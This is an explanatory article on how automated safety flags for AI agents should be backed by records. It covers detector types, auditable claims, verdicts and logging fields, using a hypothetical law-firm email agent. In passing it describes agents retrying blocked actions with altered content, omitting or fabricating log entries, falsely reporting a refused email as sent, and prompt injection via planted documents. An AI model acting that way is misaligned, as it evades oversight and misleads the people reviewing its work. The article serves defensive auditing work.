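# Evidence and audit trails for automated AI safety flags: what records must exist before a flag can justify a consequence

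## What a safety flag says, and what has to stand behind it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, such as searching files, running code, sending messages or making payments. The model can only produce text, so to act it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool (say, `send_email`) and its arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment. Separate software, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together. The harness usually also records each run in a transcript, which contains the instructions, the model's text, the tool calls and the tool outputs in order.

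Busy agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so the organisations that run them leave much of the reading to software. A safety flag is an automated output indicating that an AI system's behaviour may have broken a rule or posed a risk, and a detector is whatever raises the flag. A consequence is what people or other software do because of the flag, from holding a single message to suspending a model, closing an account or reporting somebody to an authority. Flags take almost no effort to produce, but their consequences can do considerable harm, including to people who had no part in setting up the detector.

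*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical teaching case in which a firm's document agent summarises the papers in a client's folder and can email them out. The firm promises that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026, the agent emails a file to an address outside the firm after a confirmation in its chat interface. Suppose we add a monitor that checks what the firm's agents do, and it flags this email with the words "sent without approval".

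Those three words look like a finding. They are an assertion, and nothing in them shows whether anyone may act on it.

### Four kinds of detector

How much a flag contains depends first on what raised it. The simplest detector is a fixed rule, written in advance, such as one that matches when the tool is `send_email`, the recipient's domain is not the firm's, and no approval entry precedes the call. It outputs the name of the rule and the call that matched it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a working system of this type, Aegis, which some of them helped to build. Aegis intercepts the model's tool call before it reaches the tool, scans the text in the call's arguments for signs of risk, applies the operator's policies and returns one of three decisions: allow, block or pending, which sends the call to a human reviewer. Anthropic, writing about test graders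 rather than safety monitors, says code-based checks are fast and reproducible but brittle when a valid variation does not fit the expected pattern. The same trade-off applies to safety flags. If a partner at the firm approved the email by telephone, the rule finds no approval entry and raises the flag anyway.

A trained classifier is a statistical model fitted to examples labelled harmful or harmless. It produces a score, such as 0.93, but no reason for it, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. A score of 0.93 can be read as a 93% chance of a breach only if someone has checked past scores against what turned out to be true. An email that raises no flag on Monday may raise one on Friday only because an engineer lowered the threshold in between.

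When a language model serves as judge, the operator gives a second model the transcript and written instructions, and that model writes a verdict. OpenAI runs a monitor of this kind over its internal coding agents. According to the trade news site IT Brief UK, which relays the company's account, the monitor uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to analyse the agents' tool use and internal reasoning. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff, who review the suspicious cases. Such judges can handle open-ended material that no fixed rule anticipates. But as Anthropic notes of model-based graders in general, they may give different answers to the same input, and they need calibration against human graders. A judge can also write a convincing paragraph about a missing approval when it never received the approval log.

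An anomaly alarm compares current activity with a baseline of past activity and emits an alert when the two differ enough. If the document agent had written only to one outside lawyer until March, a first message to a press address would set off the alarm. The comparison does not involve any rules, so the alert can only support the claim "new recipient". If the flag on the reviewer's screen reads "sent without approval", a person or another piece of software added that claim.

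### Artifacts, records and provenance

An artifact is a stored object that a behaviour produced or touched. In this case, the artifacts are the message, the attached file, and the tool call with its arguments. A record is a stored account of an event by an identifiable writer, such as the delivery log that the firm's mail gateway keeps. The two can overlap, since a tool call saved by the harness is both an artifact of the run and part of the harness's account of it. Provenance is the documented origin and history of an artifact or record: who made it, when, from what, and who could have changed it since.

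Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, argue that an audit should take the artifact as its unit, and that logging every model call is not enough. Their example is an agent that drafts a paper claiming that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, while the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. A complete list of calls may well contain both the sentence and the path to the log, hundreds of entries apart, with nothing to connect them. They propose storing the sentence as an object with its own identifier, linking it to the exact row of results it relies on, and attaching the outcome of any check to that sentence rather than to the whole run. The proposal concerns scientific work and is supported by argument and example rather than a trial with reviewers, but it applies quite directly to flags.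 If the monitor attaches its verdict to a session with 800 events, the reviewer has to search for the email. Attaching the verdict to one message and one file spares the reviewer that search and commits the detector's operator to a claim that a reviewer can find to be wrong.

"Artifact-bound evidence" here means evidence that a person can follow from the flag to particular stored objects. The term is not established, and related work uses several others. Nian and colleagues write of auditability, and Zhao of an auditable claim, a statement whose policy, scope, records and decision rule are all settled before anyone opens the records. Professional auditors speak of audit evidence. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, prefers "evidence claim" and distinguishes more than a dozen kinds. "Evidence record" has at least two senses. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture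 for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), it covers one action by an agent and includes the whole chain of delegation behind the action, the policy clauses that produced the decision and a cryptographic seal. In *Towards ProofWeave* (2026), it joins what the agent was attempting, what the control did about it and the policy in force at that moment, which organisations typically store separately. Most of these proposals aim to tie an assertion about an agent to stored objects and to the rule applied to them.

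Four broader terms also need to be distinguished. Observability is how much an operator can see of a running system's activity through traces and logs. Monitoring is the ongoing watch over that activity for signs of trouble, and it produces flags. Auditing means reconstructing past behaviour from trustworthy evidence and judging whether it complied with policy. Accountability, in Bovens's definition as quoted in *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), is "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences.

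The later stages seem to matter even when a gate can stop a bad email before it leaves. Nian and colleagues argue that a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed action a trace, and a human override a provenance. The gate can write this evidence as it works. Over 1,000 consecutive tool calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds while producing signed records, though this is the team's measurement of its own tool and covers only the delay. Their argument seems right because blocking is already a consequence of a flag, and often takes effect before any person has looked at the case, although they do not stress this point.

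### What a reviewer has to establish

Suppose that the flag on the March email reaches a reviewer, and that the firm proposes to take the agent out of service. Before agreeing, the reviewer has to establish that:

1. the email was in fact sent;
2. this agent sent it;
3. the rule in force on 6 March forbade it;
4. the records behind these answers are sound;
5. the detector is usually right about cases like this one;
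6. the planned response fits what the evidence supports.

Nian and colleagues give an auditor similar questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Their questions start from an incident, whereas a case that starts from a flag also involves the detector and the response.

The call to `send_email` in the transcript doesn't prove that the email went out, because the mail gateway may have refused it. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. In its example, a booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the booking exists only if there is a reservation in the database. The steps before the email was sent matter too. In a scenario from Nian and colleagues, an agent drafts an email, is blocked by a policy check, retries with altered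 content and gets a person's approval the second time. If the record holds only the final message, a reviewer cannot tell an orderly run from one that got around the rule.

It can also be unclear who sent a message. In one of Zhao's cases, the gateway shows an email from the agent's account, but the agent's own log has no entry for it. The agent may have sent it outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record identifies the sender, which is surely correct, even if the account name strongly suggests the agent. Even when the sender is known, it may be only the last link in a chain. One agent can hand a task to another, which calls a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service, and a log of the final call does not show who started the chain.

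Most of the difficulty with the rule is deciding what counts as "approval". The confirmation in the chat interface on 6 March does not count under the policy that Zhao writes for the firm. That policy requires a grant, which is a permission that a separate authorisation server issues after a signed-in person has approved the specific recipient and attachment. Under a looser policy the same confirmation might count, and the flag would then be false even though the facts about the email were the same. A reviewer therefore needs the text of the rule, in the version that applied that day, rather than the firm's one-sentence promise.

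All of these answers rest on records, and the usual technical protections for records have limits. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes when the file does. Brömme warns that a hash does not prove the content is true, a signature does not prove authorisation, and depositing a fingerprint with an outside party does not prove the log captured everything. People can also distort records as they create them. Brandes reports a survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who saw it change their organisation described the change as positive, but some said colleagues had adjusted the timing and content of records, or falsified them.

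If the records prove that the agent sent the email in breach of the rule, the monitor's error rate on other cases hardly matters. But when the records don't settle the case, the flag itself is part of the evidence, and it is only as reliable as the detector has been on similar cases. The error rate also matters wherever a consequence takes effect before review. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' test collection and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). These are good figures, but they come from a chosen set of attacks and some routine queries and file reads, so the firm can't use them to predict how the same rules would perform on a law office's correspondence.

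Brandes's work bears on the response to a flag. He studies how a claim that can't be settled by inspection or by mechanically applying an agreed rule is given a status that people act on. His cases are dataset labels, images and clinical-trial registries, but a flag that turns into a suspension follows the same path. He observes that organisations usually keep the inputs and the outcome, but less often record who applied which rule, to what material and with what limits. Later readers then read too much into the status, taking "accepted" to mean "true". The nearest public evidence comes from online platforms, which must give reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. Brandes examined 25 such statements from 25 platforms, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, with only Brandes checking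 its work.

"Sent without approval", said of the March email, could wrongly be taken to mean "the agent is unsafe" or "the employee leaked the file". Zhao's records can show that no valid grant covered the email, but not what the person who confirmed it in the chat window understood or intended. The records may therefore justify holding the agent's next external email, but they don't support a charge against that person.

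## Turning a flag into a claim that records can decide

If the monitor had labelled the March email "the agent behaved unsafely", nobody could have checked the flag, however good the firm's logs were. Because that label doesn't specify a rule, two reviewers could agree on every fact about the email and still disagree about whether sending it was unsafe. It is also unclear which actions the label covers, which logs are relevant, and what those logs would have to contain for it to be false. Zhao finds the same fault in an operator's assurance that "our agent is safe", which is too vague to check against any record.

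"Sent without approval" is better because it identifies one email and one shortcoming. But a reviewer who reads the chat log before deciding what counts as approval can still reach whichever verdict suits the firm.

### The four elements of an auditable claim

Zhao's remedy is to settle four things before reading any records: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records needed to check it and who writes them, and the rule that turns those records into a verdict. The records must also be obtainable. Zhao fills in a worksheet of this kind for the firm's promise that "a person approves every external email":

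| Element | Entry for the March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every email with an attachment that leaves the firm must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved before sending |
| Actions and period | Every message with an attached file that went from the agent to somebody outside the firm during March 2026 |
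| Records and writers | The agent's own log, which the operator supplies; the authorisation server's grant log, which the identity team exports; the mail gateway's delivery log, which the IT department exports |
| Decision rule | Use the gateway's log, if complete for March, to establish which emails went out, and look for a grant covering each one in the server's log |

The worksheet version is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single step. If the firm checked the narrow claim but kept advertising the broad one, it would mislead its clients.

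The worksheet contains a compliance claim that every email in scope met P-7. A flag on a single email means the opposite for that email, so a reviewer can rewrite it as a proposed counterexample. The flag on the March email, tx-23, becomes "tx-23 violated P-7, version 3". Zhao does not discuss flags from monitors, but the translation is straightforward. A reviewer can test both statements with the same policy, records and decision rule, and if the flag is upheld, the compliance claim for March is false.

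The choice of policy can determine whether most of a detector's findings count as violations. Nian and colleagues ran a code scanner over OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and got 680 findings. Automated triage then classed 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives, mostly because the scanner had reported real privileges that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions and that its own rules don't treat as defects.

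### Three verdicts

For a claim that every action in scope met a stated policy, Zhao allows three verdicts:

- The claim is contradicted when the required records establish that an authenticated action within its scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should hold the missing item must be complete for the relevant period.
- The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every one of those actions conforms.
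- The claim is undecidable in all other cases, and the auditor has to name the record that is missing.

Here, "undecidable" means that the available records don't settle a claim, though another record might. A claim can have all four elements and still be undecidable because a log is missing. In mathematical logic, the word has a stronger meaning and describes a question that no procedure can answer.

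Other kinds of claim need other rules. For example, to check the claim "the deployed agent is the one we documented", an auditor compares the identifiers of the model, tool definitions and controls in a run's record with those in force.

### What the method takes from accountancy

Most of this structure comes from professional assurance, in which a practitioner checks somebody's statement against stated criteria. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for statements other than past financial accounts, normally requires practitioners to turn down an engagement unless the criteria are suitable and they expect to obtain the evidence they need. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results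 with them in similar circumstances, and the standard rules out vague descriptions of expectations. "Behaved unsafely" is too vague to qualify and would not produce consistent results. In Zhao's adaptation, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence.

Neutrality probably deserves more attention than Zhao gives it. The firm writes P-7 itself, and a claim based on a laxer policy that tx-23 satisfied would still have all four elements. Under ISAE 3000, criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they produce a misleading report, and a practitioner may not agree to change the terms midway without reasonable justification. Reviewers of safety flags need similar protections, at least where the operator chooses the rule.

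Zhao takes the distinction between occurrence and completeness from the IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019), a standard for auditors of financial statements. According to ACCA, a professional body for accountants, occurrence means that the recorded transactions took place and belong to the entity, and completeness means that the books contain every transaction they should. An auditor of the document agent tests occurrence by checking that each email in the agent's log was sent. To test completeness, the auditor looks in the log for each email that was sent.

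Zhao leaves out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence, all of which affect what a verdict means. An error is material if it is large enough to matter to the people who rely on the statement. An accountant who found one bad email in a month of good ones might conclude that the statement holds "except for" that email. Zhao's rule returns "contradicted" whether there was one breach or fifty. That suits a promise about "every" email, but a reviewer choosing a consequence also needs to know the number of breaches.

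Sampling would relax the standard of proof, because Zhao's "supported" requires all of the emails. A well-chosen selection could be enough for practitioners under ISAE 3000, who aim to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptable level, on evidence that is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive". To assess their independence, practitioners must also consider such things as their financial interests in the client, their fees and any recent service as its director, whereas the four elements don't stop a firm from auditing itself.

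### One claim, five states of evidence

Zhao takes the March claim through five states of evidence. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method without measuring how well it works.

At first the auditor has only the configuration. The tool list lets the agent email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer, and the settings include an approval step. The auditor can tell from this what the agent could do, but can't decide the March claim, because a configuration does not record emails.

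Another email, tx-19, which the agent sent on 4 March, has three matching records. The agent's log lists grant g-5531. The authorisation server logged a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment hash. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. The grant was valid when the email went out, so tx-19 met P-7. Establishing the claim for all of March still requires a match for every other delivery.

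The agent's log for tx-23, the flagged email, contains a confirmation from the chat interface but no grant. The gateway's log records the delivery with a hash that matches the agent's entry. The server's log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued a grant, and it contains none covering the email. So tx-23 violated P-7, and the March claim is contradicted.

The agent's entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks the correlation identifier, a shared reference that would match it to entries elsewhere. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and Zhao says that reporting a violation would be an error, because the grant may exist but be missing from the record. The lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

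The lost hour could also affect the verdict on tx-23. Under P-7, a person may approve a grant well before the agent uses it. If the missing hour fell shortly before 15:40 on 6 March, when the agent logged tx-23, it might have contained a grant for that email, which would resolve the contradiction. Judging by the reference numbers, tx-31 appears to have come later, but a reviewer would have to check.

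In the last state, the agent's log has valid signatures and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. No grant matches the fourth. The signatures authenticate the entries that the operator supplied, but they can't show whether the agent sent an email that has no entry. The fourth email stays undecidable because its sender is unknown. An identifier for the client program that connected to the gateway might settle the question.

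A monitor that compared deliveries with grants would label tx-23, tx-31 and the fourth email "sent without approval", but only the flag on tx-23 holds up as a finding that the agent broke P-7.

### Why one violation is enough and a clean log is not

Zhao derives these verdicts from a simple model in which the agent and the team that runs it may omit actions from their own records but never invent them. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited team cannot alter those records. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

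Suppose the agent's log shows two emails, *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In one possible history of the month, those were the only emails the agent sent. In another, the agent also sent *c* without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the history without it, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Zhao calls this the same-records lemma. For any claim and any set of records, if two histories fit the records equally well and the claim is true in only one of them, the records cannot decide it.

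A gateway log that contains *c* separates the two histories by showing that the agent sent the email, though not whether anyone had approved it. If a complete grant log then contains no grant for *c*, every history that fits the records includes an email that broke the policy, so "contradicted" is right in all of them. This is Zhao's Proposition 1. The reviewer doesn't need to know anything about the agent's other emails.

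The operator's general claim is much harder to support than to contradict. Suppose the gateway delivered 200 emails with attachments in March. To support the claim, a reviewer has to match all 200 to grants and rule out any email sent by another route. The reviewer can contradict it with tx-23 and a complete grant log. A specific flag is therefore often easier to prove than the operator's claim, although a flag about something missing still depends on one log being complete. A flag that the agent had emailed a forbidden domain would not require a complete log.

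This conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions, however. The gateway's log shows only an account that people may share, so the evidence that the agent itself sent tx-23 comes from the agent's own entry. That entry is reliable evidence only if the agent's log never contains invented actions, and *Hearsay*, a preprint that Zhao cites, reports experiments with fabricated entries as well as omitted ones. The "independent" writers in the case also belong to the same firm as the agent. They are independent enough for deciding whether the agent broke a rule, but much less so if an outsider suspects the firm.

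### One missing field

A log can record every event and still lack the fields needed to decide whether a policy was followed. Nian and colleagues study structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check by comparing fields, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". They prove that a verdict is possible only if a reviewer can recover every required field about the relevant steps from all the surviving entries together. If the log's format omits one of those fields, no entry can supply it, and the policy is undecidable.

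Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but its practical effect is large. Every policy that needs the missing field becomes undecidable, and logging more events in the same format doesn't help. They measure the effect by the share of an operator's policies that the record can decide. If a firm has ten policies, four of which depend on the recipient's address, and its records omit recipients, the share falls from 1 to 0.6. No one can recover the missing field afterwards if it left no trace elsewhere. Such an omission is realistic because a draft identity standard that Zhao examines includes the requested action among its minimum audit fields, but not arguments such as the recipient.

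As stated, though, the theorem is slightly too strong. P-7 requires both a recipient and an attachment hash, so if the records contained no hashes, the theorem would imply that P-7 is undecidable for every email. But if a complete grant log contained no grant for the address that received tx-23, the email would have violated P-7 regardless of what was attached. Zhao's condition for "contradicted" handles this case correctly because it requires only that the records establish a violation, which may take fewer fields than establishing compliance.

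### Rules about meaning

Many flags concern what a text means, and the method helps much less with these. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer. No field records whether an email breaks this rule. An email that names nobody may still identify a customer by mentioning a rare illness and a small town, so somebody has to read it and judge what the recipient could work out. Nian and colleagues list such rules as an open problem, and Zhao places them out of reach.

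An operator can substitute a rule that records can decide, such as "no attachment contains a name from the client list". The verdict then applies to that rule, which would miss the rare illness and catch a harmless mention of a common surname. The operator could instead accept human judgement but fix its form in advance. Two reviewers who have not seen the flag could each compare the email with written examples, and the flag would stand only if they agreed. This might satisfy the ISAE 3000 test of reliability if different pairs of reviewers usually reached the same answer, but neither Zhao nor Nian and colleagues try it.

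This is a serious limit because the method works best on flags from fixed rules, which need it least. Those flags already come with a policy, a list of fields and a condition. When a language model judges a transcript "deceptive" or "unsafe", the reviewer has far less to convert into a checkable claim.

Even for structural rules, the evidence is limited. Zhao says the method is untested and sketches a trial. Testers would plant known violations in cases with complete reference records, then delete fields, whole logs or the independent record, and re-sign a shortened log. They would count correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false findings of contradiction, and time each check. Nian and colleagues have not taken a deployed system through a complete audit either. The logic holds under its assumptions, but neither Zhao nor Nian and colleagues show whether two reviewers would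 fill in the worksheet the same way, or how often ordinary company logs would yield an answer other than "undecidable".

### When the record is silent

If "undecidable" turns out to be a common result, it matters a great deal whom the doubt counts against. Zhao asks, as a discussion question, whether silence should ever count as a violation.

The case for counting undecidable flags is based on incentives. The operator chooses which fields to log and how long to keep them. A firm that kept no grant log could never receive a verdict of "contradicted" under P-7. If undecidable flags lapsed, the firms with the best records would be the easiest to catch.

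On the other hand, a botched storage migration is not evidence of whether somebody approved tx-31. Treating the gap as a breach would produce false findings about emails that people had properly approved, and those people might suffer for it. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the conclusion, declines to give one or withdraws. An adverse conclusion, that the statement is materially wrong, requires evidence of the error.

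If the practitioner declines to reach a conclusion, the client still loses the endorsement it wanted for its statement. Withholding information can have worse consequences for the client, because the practitioner must ask it to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. If the client refuses, the practitioner has to reassess the client's integrity and consider what the refusal implies for the rest of the evidence.

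The same approach seems right for flags. Missing records should count against whoever makes a claim that depends on them. Because an hour of records is lost, the firm can no longer claim that a person approved every email in March, and the monitor's operator cannot claim that tx-31 went out without approval. The incentive problem needs a separate rule requiring the firm to keep every grant record for a stated period. The lost hour would show that the firm had broken that rule, and a reviewer could act on the breach without guessing what the missing entries contained.

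Better logs would also leave fewer gaps to argue about. Nian and colleagues point out that a reviewer often cannot tell from a record whether an approval step never happened or nobody recorded it. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of a run may be necessary, and regard the measurement problem as open. If the agent's log showed that the approval step for tx-31 had opened and then closed without a grant, the reviewer would have some evidence of a breach even with the server's log gone.

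## What the record of the behaviour must contain

The verdicts on the March emails depended on a recipient, an attachment hash and a grant. Other flags will need different fields, and the operator has to decide what to log before knowing which flags will come up. A practical way to decide is to go through a run from beginning to end and keep whatever a reviewer would need to reconstruct each step.

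### One step of a run

The step in which the document agent sends tx-23 begins with what the model received: the operator's instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation and the text of any files the agent had opened. Without a record of these, a reviewer can't tell where the idea of sending the email came from. The user may have asked for it, or a document in the client's folder may have contained a planted instruction to forward the file, an attack called prompt injection. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system for resuming agent runs from an earlier point. The system stores the full list of messages with every model call, along with the model's settings, the tool definitions and the response.

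The model's response contains the tool call as the model wrote it, which isn't always the call that runs. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an approver can modify a call before it runs, and the event reference, *inspect_ai.event*, documents a separate field for the modified version. If the log kept only one version, nobody could tell whether the model or the approver had chosen a message's recipient, for example.

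The arguments that determine an email's effect are its recipients, its text and the attached file. Recording only the file's path is not enough, because somebody may overwrite the file before the review. A hash taken when the email is sent lets a reviewer match the attachment to a grant under P-7, but the reviewer cannot tell from the hash whether the attachment named a customer. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a proposed log format, accepts either the tool's result or file hashes for a finished call. An operator with rules about content would also have to keep the files.

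The same format logs a call and its result as two events that share an identifier. If the result never arrives, the log still contains the call and shows that its result is missing. The result shows what information the agent had when it took its next step. If the email gateway returned "refused" and the agent told the user that the email had been sent, only the stored reply proves that the agent had received information contradicting its claim.

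A reviewer also needs the state of the environment before and after the call, to see what the call changed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) asks for a reference to the resulting state at every step, and warns against pointing to the "current repository state", which will have changed by the time of the review. A diff lists what changed, while hashes of the two states show only whether they differ. An error message can't replace this comparison, because a command may report failure after altering part of the environment.

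The record should end with the outcome, which the operator often has to obtain from the system the agent acted on, such as the mail gateway. The outcome should include how the run ended. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) keeps each run's termination status so that readers can tell failures in the agent's work from infrastructure failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping runs that ended in timeouts or malformed output, which evaluation teams often discard. That seems right for safety flags too, since an agent may do something harmful just before the connection drops.

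### Facts about the whole run

Some facts apply to every step, so the harness can store them once per run, as long as it adds a new entry whenever one changes.

| Fact | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Model requested and model that responded | Which model wrote the call? |
| System prompt, in the version used | Had the operator told the agent to get a grant before sending? |
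| Tool definitions given to the model | Did the model have any way of knowing that `send_email` reaches people outside the firm? |
| Harness version and settings | Did the software that ran the call include the approval step? |
| Policy version | Which text of P-7 applied on 6 March? |
| Permissions and credentials | Who had given the agent access to this folder and to outgoing mail? |
| Identity of the requester | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
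| Chain of delegation | Who started the task, and through which agents did it pass? |

The record has two entries for the model because a request may use a general name while a particular release answers it. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of field names from an open-source project that standardises software telemetry, has a separate field for each, with `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613` as examples. An operator who logs only the general name may be unable to show later which release produced the flagged call. The same problem arises with any setting the harness fills in by default, which is why *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* keeps both the requested and the resolved configuration.

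A log can be valid under *Agentic process evidence* without identifying the agent, because the agent's name, identifier and version are all optional. Identity can also be lost when a run stops and restarts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping identities stable across a restart, so that a reviewer can see whether a result changed because of a new decision, a new actor or something left over from before the interruption.

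### Blocked attempts, retries, fallbacks and approvals

A log of completed actions can hide a workaround, as the retried email from Nian and colleagues showed, and it can also lead to the wrong verdict. Suppose the firm adds a rule that the agent must not resend a document that the firm's content check has blocked. In one run, the agent packs a document into an archive, a user approves the archive, and the agent emails it. In a second run, the agent does the same, but only after the check has blocked the unarchived document because it contains client names. If the log omits blocked attempts, both runs appear to comply. An entry for the blocked attempt, with the document's hash, would show that the second run broke the rule.

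A missing retry record can instead make an agent look guilty. Suppose the gateway accepts an email but its reply times out, so the harness repeats the call. The gateway's log then shows two deliveries, while the agent's log shows one call. This kind of mismatch left the fourth March email undecidable. A retry event that refers back to the first call would explain the extra delivery. Fallbacks affect which model a remedy should target. If the harness switches to a second model because the first is unavailable, and the second sends the email, suspending the first would not prevent a repeat.

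For an approval, the log needs to record what the approver was shown as well as what they decided. Inspect's approval event has fields for the approver's name, an explanation, the view presented for approval and one of five decisions: approve, modify, reject, escalate or terminate. The view matters for P-7 because an approver who saw only "Send email?" did not approve a particular recipient or attachment.

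*Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness built around permission checks, turns these requirements into rules that software can test. Every attempted tool call should have a permission-decision event. A call that runs should also have a start event and an event marking its completion or failure, while a denied or cancelled call should have a decision and a "cancelled" outcome. A program can then search a log for calls without decisions and starts without endings, but it can't find a call that left no event.

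Public descriptions of agent systems cover actions in much more detail than the controls for stopping or challenging them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public artifacts, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance documents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them. Only six clearly showed where a person or a policy could stop an action, and one showed how somebody could challenge it afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with plenty of runtime detail, so the sample isn't representative, and systems may have controls that their makers don't describe. Still, an outside reviewer with only these documents would usually not know which approval events to ask for.

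### Measuring coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues define measures for how much of a run a record preserves. They start from the policy-relevant steps, which the deployment has to specify and which include tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations. The *action coverage rate* (ACR) is the share of these steps about which the record preserves at least one field:

ACR = relevant steps with any recorded field ÷ all relevant steps

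*Record fidelity* (RF) measures the quality of the entries. For each step that the record covers, the reviewer lists the smallest set of fields needed to reconstruct the step's external effect, then calculates what fraction of those fields survives across all entries about that step. RF is the average of these fractions.

Here is an invented run with five relevant steps:

| Step | Fields needed | Fields in the record | Fraction |
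|---|---|---|---|
| Read the client's document | path, content hash | path, content hash | 2/2 |
| Try to email it; blocked | recipient, attachment hash, decision | no entry | not counted |
| Obtain approval | approver, recipient, attachment hash, decision | decision | 1/4 |
| Send the email | recipient, text, attachment hash, result | recipient, result | 2/4 |
| Save a note in the folder | path, content hash | path | 1/2 |

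The record covers every step except the blocked attempt, four of five, so ACR is 0.8. RF is (1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4, or about 0.56. The blocked attempt doesn't lower RF, because RF averages only the covered steps. An operator could therefore raise RF to 0.67 by deleting the worst entry, the approval, though ACR would fall to 0.6. Neither figure means much without the other.

Both measures also give every step equal weight. A log of a thousand well-recorded file reads and one email without a recipient would score close to 1 on each, even if the email were the only flagged step. For a particular flag, checking the fields that its rule requires is more useful.

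Two further measures deal with phases, which are unbroken stretches of a run with the same label, such as "approval" or "retry". *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of phases whose existence and label a reviewer can infer from the record. *Gap burden* is the total length of the remaining phases, in steps or time. Nian and colleagues explain that both are needed because, when a record covers 90% of phases, the missing phase may have lasted one step or a thousand.

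*Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant steps for which a reviewer can recover the whole chain of responsibility, from whatever carried out the step back to the person or organisation that initiated it. A step with only a partial chain does not count towards the share. If the invented log named the agent in every entry but never the user who gave it the task, its attribution completeness would be 0.

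All of these measures compare the record with what happened, which an operator can't establish from its own log alone. Testers can compute ACR in a staged run with a known list of steps, or estimate it against an independent log such as the mail gateway's. Nian and colleagues leave the thresholds to each deployment and offer no empirical guidance on setting them.

### Formats in use

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes raw agent logs as unstructured text without a common standard, and points to OpenTelemetry's conventions as the attempt to provide one across frameworks. These conventions cover much of what the record of a single step must contain: system instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions, and the identifier, arguments and result of each tool call. They also include fields for the agent's name and version.

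The list has no field for an approval, the person who made the request or a chain of delegation. The field for a tool's result applies only when the call succeeds, so a reviewer must look elsewhere for details of a failure. OpenTelemetry warns that messages and arguments are likely to contain personal data, a concern for a law firm. Operators may also shorten or filter the messages, and OpenTelemetry recommends omitting non-essential parts of tool definitions by default because of their size. A log can therefore follow the conventions and still lack the passage that a flag is about.

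The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), written for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that, as of 21 August, they had the status "Development" and no official release. The fields missing from the earlier list may yet be added. In the meantime, a reviewer needs to know which version of the format a log follows.

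Inspect's logs are more detailed, because researchers use them to study what a model did in a test. Each log records the task, the model, the settings and every test case. Within each case, it records model calls, tool calls, approvals, errors and state changes as separate events. When somebody reruns a failed evaluation, Inspect writes a new file and leaves the old one in place. If a researcher corrects a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and records who changed it and why.

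But Inspect's default logs leave gaps. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect stores the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that fail, unless the user asks for all of them. For the other calls, a reviewer still has the structured model event but can't compare it with what was sent to the provider. Inspect also cuts the input and output of sandbox commands (those run in an isolated test environment) to 100 lines in their event, so evidence after line 100 would have to come from another event. It records only the number of times a model request was retried. That is probably harmless for a request that just produces text, but it would not be for a tool that sends emails.

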